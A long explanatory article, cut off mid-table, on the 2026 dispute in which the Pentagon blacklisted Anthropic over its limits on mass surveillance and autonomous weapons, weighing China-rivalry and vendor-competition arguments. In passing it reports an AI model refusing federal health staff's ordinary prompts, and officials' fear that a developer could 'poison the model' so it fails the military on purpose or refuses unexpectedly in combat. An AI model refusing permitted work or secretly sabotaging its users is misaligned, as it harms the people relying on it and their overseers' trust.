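# Rivalry with China and competition between AI firms as arguments about government pressure on vendors that limit military use

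## The two arguments and the terms they use

Some companies that sell artificial intelligence to armed forces forbid certain uses of it. The best-known case is Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. Its contract to supply the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted the firm. Hardly anyone disputes that a government may switch to another supplier, but people disagree about whether it may also punish the vendor or force it to sell.

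Two arguments keep coming up in the answers. The rivalry argument starts from competition between great powers, above all the United States and China. The competition argument starts from the presence of other AI firms that could do the same work. People have used each argument both to defend pressure on vendors and to oppose it.

### Usage restrictions and "all lawful uses"

A usage restriction is a contract term or company policy that forbids certain uses of a vendor's model. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, explained in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that such restrictions are routine in government purchasing. When an agency buys software as an ordinary commercial product, it starts from the vendor's standard terms and has to bargain, and often pay, for wider rights. Under other purchasing methods, the agency and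 vendor negotiate all the terms. The Pentagon used one of those methods in 2025 to make agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

An "all lawful uses" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it. In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

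A clause that permits all lawful uses conflicts with a vendor's restriction wherever the law allows something the vendor objects to. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave an example in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026). Weather apps and similar apps collect the location of people's phones, and data brokers sell it. An agency may buy that data without the law counting the purchase as surveillance. The time an analyst needs to piece together one person's life used to protect most people, but AI removes that limit. A vendor's ban on mass surveillance could cover this practice, which the "all lawful uses" clause would allow.

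A firm can also take a position in between. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its own Pentagon contract, and the passages it has published mostly refer to existing law. But OpenAI says it runs the models on its own cloud and keeps full discretion over the filters that monitor their use. Tillipman pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether the contract's permission or OpenAI's discretion prevails if a filter blocks a lawful use, because the relevant terms are secret.

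That filter would be a vendor veto, a supplier's power to stop or block a military use. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe several forms: refusals built into the model, updates that change what the model will do, and the threat of withdrawing service. They propose designing military systems so that one model can replace another. President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which orders the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on.

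### The steps of pressure

The government's mildest step is to decline to buy from a vendor. A stronger one is to cancel an existing contract. The June memorandum made cancellation a general policy, directing agencies to end contracts and subcontracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's principles. Waivers last at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, read this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

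Up to this point the government acts much as any large customer could. A supply chain risk designation, by contrast, is a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. It also limits how other companies can use those products. In Ball's example, Microsoft could keep using Claude in its offices but not to fulfil a Pentagon contract. A wider step is to exclude the firm from all federal work, including work for civilian agencies, as Trump ordered in Anthropic's case.

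A secondary boycott is harsher still. It is an order that third parties, here defence contractors, stop all dealings with the targeted company. Hegseth announced one against Anthropic on social media, though the formal designation that followed was narrower. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained the effect of the broad version in a conversation with Benjamin Wittes, published as *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amazon and Google, both defence contractors, provide much of Anthropic's computing power, and Anthropic could not run its models if they had to cut it off.

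The last step is compelled supply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing private industry in the name of national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separated three demands that the government might make under it:

- It could move its own orders to the front of the queue, a power that agencies use regularly and that nobody contests here.
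- It could require Anthropic to supply Claude without the usage restrictions. The law is unclear on this, though its broad wording arguably favours the government.
- It could order Anthropic to retrain Claude and strip out the safeguards. This is the hardest to defend, since a retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not plainly let the government demand one.

Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* (2026) that even if the government could force Anthropic to train a new model, it could not in practice make the company train a good one. Still, a threat can work without being tested in court, and Rozenshtein thought the legal uncertainty might be deliberate.

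The blogger Scott Alexander ranked the steps differently in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (2026), considering compelled supply less bad than the designation because the designation could destroy the company. The two steps are also hard to reconcile, since the designation treats the product as a danger while compelled supply treats it as indispensable. Hegseth threatened both in the same week. Rozenshtein could reconcile them only by supposing that the danger lies in the contract terms, so that Claude becomes safe to use once the terms are removed, and did not find that explanation convincing.

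### The rivalry argument

As a case for pressure, the argument has four premises:

1. Rival states put AI into their armed forces without any company able to refuse.
2. Refusals by American vendors slow the US military's adoption of AI.
3. Slower adoption costs military advantage.
4. Government pressure removes the refusals.

The conclusion that the government should apply pressure depends on a further assumption, that the pressure does less damage to military advantage than the refusals do. Defenders of the conclusion rarely state this assumption.

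Analysts outside government have stated the first premise as firmly as officials. Fattahi (2026), in *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, wrote that China's policy of drawing civilian companies into military technology meets "no equivalent corporate resistance". Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, said that Chinese firms are legally required to support state objectives, while American firms may legally attach conditions or decline to take part. Rostoum left open whether this difference is a disadvantage for the United States or a choice about how to exercise power.

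The case for the second premise comes mainly from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in a podcast covered by SecurityWeek in *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* (2026). Michael described putting scenarios to Anthropic over three months of talks. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Anthropic offered an exception for that, and another for drone swarms. Michael concluded that exceptions could not work, since nobody can list in advance everything the military might do with AI over the next 20 years. His complaint is about future delay. Ball knew of no operation that the restrictions had already slowed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same in a statement that *Anthropic and the DoW* (2026) reproduces in full.

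On the third premise, Hegseth's memorandum states that "Speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend. Amodei replied that today's models are too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops. If he is right, refusing this use gives up no advantage, however fast China moves.

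Others cite the same rivalry to argue against pressure. They say the leading American AI firms are a large part of the country's advantage, so a government that damages one of them helps its rivals. Ball described two ways that pressure does this damage. AI development requires enormous amounts of capital, and investors avoid a firm that the state may try to ruin. Foreign customers also trust American technology companies partly because those companies are not instruments of the state, as they assume Chinese companies are. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim also invoked China when they objected to the threat of compulsion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). They warned that misuse of the Defense Production Act would break the bipartisan support for it. Officials inside the government used the argument too. The Philadelphia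 Inquirer (2026) reported that senior officials at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, said they needed Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

Both camps therefore agree that AI matters a great deal to military power, as Anthropic had said for years. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) finds it ironic that officials could take the company's claim that AI is too powerful to spread freely and conclude that it is too powerful to leave to a private firm.

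Officials also make an argument that does not depend on China. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that elected and appointed leaders must have exclusive control of technology embedded in the military, and that the Pentagon cannot trust a system that a company can switch off. Ball called this principle "entirely defensible". The principle would apply equally if the country had no rivals, so it cannot by itself show that rivalry requires any action. It also does not establish how much pressure the government may put on firms, since the government can keep exclusive control by refusing to buy from firms that want some of that control.

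### The competition argument

That reply leads straight to the competition argument, which in its usual form opposes pressure:

1. Several firms sell models good enough for military work.
2. At least one of them will accept the government's terms.
3. The government can switch to that firm at a bearable cost.
4. Losing the business is penalty enough for the firm that refused.

It follows that the government should decline to buy, or cancel, and leave it there.

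Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, and Nathan Sanders made the case in market terms in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). They wrote that the top models perform about equally well, with users preferring the best model from one company to lower-ranked ones only about six times in ten. Even if every large company refused, the Pentagon could use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. Schneier and Sanders thought the military was entitled to demand products that met its needs, and that Anthropic's stand was mostly posturing with some commercial value. They considered only the government's threats out of place.

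Alexander had more sympathy for Anthropic but also advised the Pentagon to cancel the contract, pay any damages it provides for, and connect OpenAI's or Google's models to its classified networks. If those firms also refused, it could use xAI's Grok. Alexander conceded that AI's strategic importance might have made this a national security matter if Anthropic had been the only supplier. Ball wrote in a March 2026 essay that the rational response was to cancel the contract and say publicly that such limits are unacceptable. Alex Irpan, who joined employees of OpenAI and Google in supporting Anthropic in court, quoted that line with approval in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*.

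In the interview, Ball also raised the best objection, which is that the number of competitors doesn't matter if the wrong is a private company making public policy through its contracts. That is true, but the company's influence over military policy ends with the contract. That leaves deterrence, where the fourth premise looks weaker. Lee compared the $200 million contract with Anthropic's projected 2026 revenue of $18 billion, of which it is about one per cent. A government that only wants a supplier needs no penalty, but losing one per cent of a year's revenue is too little to deter every other vendor from setting limits.

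Competition can also support the case for pressure, because harsh treatment of one firm does the military little harm if substitutes are plentiful. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios, in *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026), that replacing Claude would cause some disruption but that other systems would be sufficient for the Pentagon's aims. Some critics of pressure hold both that Claude is easy to replace and that losing it would weaken national security. These claims are in tension, and critics who make both need to specify whether they mean that the loss is temporary or that the lasting harm falls on the American industry and its investors.

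The argument is a problem for anyone who supports the limits, because if some rival always says yes, the Pentagon gets its surveillance tool or autonomous weapon anyway. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a military that uses several suppliers at once weakens each one's power to enforce its own policy. Competition may also weaken the limits beforehand, since a firm that expects to be replaced has less reason to insist on them. Schneier and Sanders therefore argued that Congress should restrict military uses the public finds unacceptable, because no company's scruples could reliably prevent them.

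### How many suppliers are enough?

An illustrative calculation shows how much the number of suppliers matters. Suppose n firms have capable models and each accepts the government's terms with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all refuse is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Capable suppliers (n) | At least one accepts, p = 0.5 | At least one accepts, p = 0.2 |
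|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 83% |

A buyer with eight firms to choose from will probably find one that accepts, even if each firm is four times as likely to refuse as to accept. Refusals give little protection even with fewer suppliers. If four suppliers are each as likely to refuse as to accept, all four will refuse only about 6% of the time. Eight is a realistic number, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum reports that eight AI companies reached agreements with the Pentagon in May, though their models may not be interchangeable.

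The calculation can be wrong for two reasons. The first is that a firm counts towards n only if it can serve as a substitute supplier, which requires a model that is both good enough and cleared for classified networks. Until late February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on those networks, and Fattahi estimated that certifying another would take 6 to 18 months or more. During that period, n was therefore close to one, regardless of how many firms competed in the commercial market.

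The other is that firms may not decide independently. If four firms follow a common decision, they amount to a single supplier, and the 94% falls back to 50%. That seemed possible in February, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's red lines. But the link between firms can also favour the government. According to Fattahi, Pentagon officials acknowledged that the confrontation with Anthropic helped set the tone for their talks with the other three companies. Pressure on one vendor may then raise p for the rest, which gives officials a reason to apply it even when they could switch vendors.

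So the choice between the arguments depends on facts that neither can supply:

- Does China's military really get the AI it wants without companies refusing, and does it field that AI faster as a result?
- Did Anthropic's restrictions delay or block anything the US military was trying to do?
- How long did it take to replace Claude on secret networks, and were the replacements as good?
- How much did the blacklisting cost Anthropic, and did it make other firms more compliant or more wary of defence work?
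- When technology companies refused military work in earlier years, did a rival step in, and on what terms?

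## How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

### Claude enters defence work

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of the relationship is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit over the blacklisting. The two sides agreed on most of the facts in it. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, through Anthropic's business partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches.

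The Pentagon's terms contained the two disputed limits throughout this time. No Pentagon official identified a supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. He told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology news site, that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". He thought the contract would have suited an insurance company better than an army. He said one term forbade using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with physical force such as bombs or missiles.

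He had some grounds for complaint. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* quotes Anthropic's general usage policy, which forbids designing weapons and tracking anyone's location without consent, including for "battlefield management applications". A military could do little with a product on those terms. But the Pentagon's partners had a looser policy, which by January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

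### What Anthropic would not permit

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for offering AI models to its three million personnel. Pentagon officials told Anthropic that it must first remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, estimated in a CBS News interview that the company had accepted 98 or 99 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted to do.

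One of the remaining limits covered the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not partially autonomous ones such as those in use in Ukraine. Amodei gave two reasons for this limit. The first was that AI models are unpredictable in ways nobody has solved, so a weapon controlled by a model might shoot civilians or friendly troops. The second was accountability. He asked who would be able to say no if one person or a few people commanded an army of 10 million drones, with no soldiers in between to use their own judgement.

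Amodei did not want the ban on fully autonomous weapons to be permanent. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The Pentagon did not take up the offer. Amodei told CBS that officials weren't interested in testing prototypes unless they could do whatever they wanted from the start.

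The other limit covered mass surveillance of Americans but left the Pentagon free to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Amodei was mainly concerned about the practice Ball described, using AI to analyse commercially bought data. He thought the law allowed it only because legislators had not foreseen what AI could do. In emails to Michael, he also raised a technical worry, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

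Michael called both issues "red herrings". He said the Pentagon is not the FBI and has no interest in spying on Americans. But in the podcast that SecurityWeek covered, he also complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people using their AI system". He thought this hypocritical of a company that gathers text from the whole internet to train its models. His complaint suggests that the surveillance limit did cover something the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, though Michael would not have called it surveillance.

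### The January memorandum

Hegseth signed the AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, during these talks. It was one of three memoranda the Pentagon issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. The AI strategy's order to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts rests on claims about rivals, speed and risk.

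Hegseth wrote little about rivals in the Department of War memorandum. He wrote that the US military must "build on its lead over our adversaries" and that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, but he did not name China or any other country. By his account, the United States is ahead and risks losing its lead.

He said the military should have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and that officials should treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. A new board would meet every month and could waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law. He also said officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

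Hegseth's argument is weakest on risk. He ranked the danger of slowness above that of imperfect alignment without estimating either or distinguishing between uses. The ranking is plausible for a model that summarises maintenance reports, but much less obvious for one that chooses whom to shoot, which was the use Anthropic had refused. He also gave no example of a vendor's restriction that had slowed the military down. The order against restrictions appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism", next to a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'".

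Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth praised competition for driving American AI and told programme managers to build systems whose parts they could replace "at commercial velocity". A military with such systems could drop any vendor whose terms it disliked and would have little need to punish one. Hegseth allowed 180 days, until early July, for the new clause to go into contracts, but Anthropic was given less than two months.

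### Michael's case for unrestricted use

Michael argued mainly from his scenarios of the Chinese hypersonic missile and the drone swarm. The missile example came from planning for Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in space. The system would have about 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy, choose an interceptor and fire. Nobody can station human operators in orbit, and an operator on the ground might not be able to tell the objects apart by eye. Michael considered automation low-risk here because the weapon would be in space, firing at an incoming attack. In the other scenario, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and Michael asked "who could oppose" having AI direct a laser to shoot them down.

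Anthropic did not oppose it and offered exceptions in both cases, so neither shows that the Pentagon needed what Anthropic was refusing. In each, a machine fires at another machine to protect people, whereas Amodei feared machines choosing human targets.

But the scenarios do support a broader point of Michael's. A ban on a whole category of weapons will catch some uses it was never meant to forbid, and somebody has to find those uses in advance. A senior Pentagon official made this point to Semafor: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception" (Albergotti 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). This is a real drawback of usage restrictions. A better definition can reduce it, for example by exempting all defence against missiles and drones, but no definition will remove it.

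Michael also wanted a partner who was "not going to wig out in the middle" as the military gave more autonomy to drone swarms and underwater vehicles. The military intends to do this partly because China could do the same. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he said that the Pentagon had to prepare for what China was doing and would therefore never promise a company in writing not to defend itself.

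When CBS put a similar argument to Amodei, he answered it separately for each limit. He said mass surveillance of Americans does nothing to help the country catch up with its adversaries. On autonomous weapons he conceded a good deal, saying "I actually am concerned that we may need to keep up." He disagreed with Michael about timing because he thought the technology was not ready. Whether it is ready is largely a technical question, and rivalry with China does not help answer it, though it does make a working autonomous weapon more valuable. Anthropic based its answer on its own training and testing of Claude, while Michael pointed to the Pentagon's existing policies and safety tests and to new procedures that would match the degree of autonomy to the risk.

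Michael's argument from democracy did not depend on rivalry with China. In February he said that Congress writes the laws, agencies write the regulations, and a company that adds its own rules on top is doing something "not democratic". Amodei partly agreed. He told CBS that it was Congress's job to set the limits, and that a private company and the Pentagon arguing over them was no long-term solution. But he thought Anthropic should hold its position until Congress acted, because its staff could see where the technology was advancing faster than the law. Michael thought existing law was enough.

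### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said nothing to suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

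He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Michael told CBS on 26 February that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the federal laws against military surveillance of Americans and its own long-standing policies on autonomous weapons. It had also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. When CBS asked why the Pentagon would not rule out the two uses in the contract, Michael replied that law and policy already ruled them out. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said.

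Anthropic answered that the new wording made "virtually no progress" and came with legal language that would let the Pentagon set the safeguards aside at will. Amodei later cited the phrase "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate" as an example. The Pentagon's promise to obey existing law also did not address Anthropic's complaint about surveillance, which was that existing law permits it. On autonomous weapons, the promise referred to the Pentagon's own policies, which the Pentagon can change.

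If the law and the Pentagon's rules already forbade both uses, as Michael answered, a written ban would hardly have restricted the military further. His remark about China shows that he opposed one because he wanted to keep the option of changing the rules. That is reasonable for a defence official to want, but it also means that Anthropic was right to doubt that the existing rules would protect what its limits protected.

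Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose contractors who shared its views. He said that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, Anthropic would help move the work to another provider and keep its models available for as long as the military needed them, on the terms Anthropic had proposed. He had made similar offers in his private emails to Michael.

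### From the posts of 27 February to the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He threatened to use the full power of the presidency against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it did not help during the phase-out.

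A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic had given "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and that its true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced the secondary boycott, effective immediately. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the military moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

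Michael finished the formal justification, a four-page risk memo, on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation in a post. Hegseth signed it on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. The letter excluded the company only from supplying national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the courts that later reviewed his use of them reached opposite conclusions about whether he had acted lawfully.

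Michael wrote in the memo that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into an unacceptable threat. He complained that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in the military's chain of decisions, and used the press against the Pentagon during the talks. He also wrote that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. The complaints about the approval role and the operation are the main factual basis for Hegseth's charge of a veto.

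### Did Anthropic have a veto?

The claim about an approval role dates to a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would let its models help stop hypersonic missiles headed for the United States, given its ban on autonomous weapons. By his account, Anthropic was willing to consider an exception but told him to "just call me every time" he needed one. In a sworn declaration, he said the Pentagon would have had to call for authorisation in real time. If Anthropic seriously proposed this, the proposal was indefensible, because a commander with only 90 seconds to respond could not call a company in San Francisco first.

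Anthropic called the story "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. Both accounts may be partly true, because someone could have made a careless remark in a meeting while the written drafts contained a proper exception. The drafts matter more because the contract would have bound the military. The two sides exchanged draft language for three months, and the District Court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions.

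The question about an operation arose after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early January 2026. The data analytics company Palantir, which supplies Claude to the military as part of its own software, worked on the raid. Afterwards a senior Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used in it. A Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was trying to get classified information and implying that it might withdraw its software, or add a guardrail, if it disliked how the military had used Claude.

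Anthropic denied this too, and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Michael's account of the threat is second-hand at best, since it describes what a Palantir executive believed an Anthropic executive had implied. The government's evidence does not establish whether the question was about morality, legality or how well Claude had performed. Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop or limit anything, and Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to the use. Still, a defence official who hears that a supplier is asking questions about a secret raid has reason to find out what the supplier could do about it.

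The District Court found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were "a purely contractual limit" that it had no technical means to enforce. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type into it. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before the Pentagon decided whether to use it.

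The government offered no evidence against this description, and its position shifted. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

The remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgements into a future model. In March Michael had spoken of a rogue developer who could "poison the model" so that it failed the military on purpose. Nobody can rule this out completely, because even experts cannot fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers. But the same is true of every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other. Its case then depended on Anthropic's motive.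 Anthropic had said publicly that some military uses violated its values, so the government argued that the Pentagon could no longer trust it. But a company that states its objections openly and offers to help its customer leave is an unlikely suspect for secret sabotage, and the government could not point to any sign that anyone at Anthropic had planned it.

A model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company making a decision at the time. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude rejected some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The military had its own version and could test it beforehand on realistic tasks, but the incident makes Michael's worry about an unexpected refusal in combat more credible than his worry about an off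 switch.

Anthropic did have some power, but Hegseth greatly exaggerated it when he called it a veto over operational decisions. Its contract forbade two uses, and the Pentagon would have had to comply if it honoured the contract. Anthropic could also have declined to supply its next model, which matters because the military wants every new model within 30 days. That could eventually have left the Pentagon with an ageing model, but it could not have stopped an operation already under way.

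The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the federal appeals court in Washington. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In O'Neill's (2026) *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, the institute argued that a company that sells into the defence system and presents itself as indispensable to the country's future cannot then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. It said that officials who answer to the public must make decisions about war, so operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure". This argument does not depend on there being an off switch. In August, the institute added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's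 ability to withhold access or set conditions on it can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memo. Commanders need to know that a tool they plan around will be available, and a restriction matters more once the military has built its systems on the product, because replacing it then takes months. A vendor could exploit that by offering easy terms at first and tightening them later, but Anthropic didn't. The Pentagon accepted both limits from the start, worked under them, and then demanded that Anthropic remove them. The institute's test is also very broad. Almost any supplier can decline to renew a contract or to sell the next version of its product, and if that alone makes it a supply chain risk, the term covers most of the companies that sell software to the military.

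### Essential and dangerous at once

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats, to force the company to supply the Pentagon and to blacklist it, "inherently contradictory". Officials never published a direct answer. The closest they came was Michael's account of the weeks after the Maduro raid, which Ma (2026) reported in Fortune's *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. When Michael heard about Anthropic's question to Palantir, he wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused in the next fight. He took this to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

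A supplier with no substitute can be both essential and dangerous. On this view, the Pentagon would compel the supplier to keep providing its product during the months before a replacement was ready, then exclude it. Michael told CBS News that no company would remove software the department was using "until we have an alternative". The six-month phase-out and the military's continued use of Claude to identify possible targets in the war with Iran both fit this account.

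Dependence on one supplier, however, is a reason to add suppliers. Michael himself said he wanted every leading AI company on the same terms "because I need redundancy". He had also counted Anthropic among America's "national champions" in AI as late as February, and said he wanted it to succeed. Permanently excluding one of the few capable companies leaves the military with less redundancy than keeping it and adding others.

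The dependence account also fits badly with the fear of sabotage. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The email makes sense if the restrictions were the only problem, which is how Rozenshtein had tried to reconcile the two threats, but then cancelling the contract would have solved that problem. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If Michael believed that, he had no reason to seek a deal.

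Hegseth and Michael also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, which both threats depended on. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, in which case it had no need to compel Anthropic, while Michael was alarmed that it had no other vendor to turn to. Each was partly right in late February. xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work and other companies were close to agreeing, but the military still relied on Claude.

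## Whether China's military gets AI without company refusals

The rivalry argument for pressure starts from the premise that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets the AI it wants because no Chinese company can refuse it. Fattahi concluded that this gives China "a structural edge in the speed of military AI deployment", even where its technology is behind. Elly Rostoum of CEPA wrote that Chinese firms are unlikely to resist military work "and in law, unable to". ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reproduces a post in which a commenter on a Taiwanese forum asked whether the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek would dare to tell the PLA how it could use the company's model.

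Much of this is right. The PLA has thousands of willing suppliers, and it can use some of China's best models without asking the companies that made them. But there is little evidence that the companies sell because the law forces them to, and none that the lack of refusals has put the PLA ahead of the US military.

### What Chinese law requires

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its history from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence planning. The policy works largely by opening defence contracts to more bidders and encouraging competition. The government has used the term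 less often in public in recent years, but its goals have not changed.

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Authorities may detain or prosecute anyone who "obstructs" that work. According to WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to help. A company that refused a request therefore could not be sure whether it had committed an offence. A Canadian government publication, *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, describes the law as partly codifying what the agencies already did.

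This law covers intelligence work, which clearly includes a demand for a company's user data but may not include an order for missile-guidance software. Two other laws go beyond intelligence work. The National Security Law of 2015 also obliges organisations to give military bodies necessary support. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation, and organisations must comply.

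In a war over Taiwan, a Chinese AI company would have no lawful way to refuse. In peacetime its duties are broad and vague, and the wording of the laws doesn't support Rostoum's claim that companies are "unable" to refuse. People may still comply with a vague duty if they fear detention. The laws don't show how often the PLA relies on that fear, so its purchases and suppliers are better evidence.

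### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has published two large studies of the PLA's purchasing. For the first, they collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a keyword search and an OpenAI model to classify each notice, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including drones, virtual reality and data processing as well as language models.

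The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts:

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
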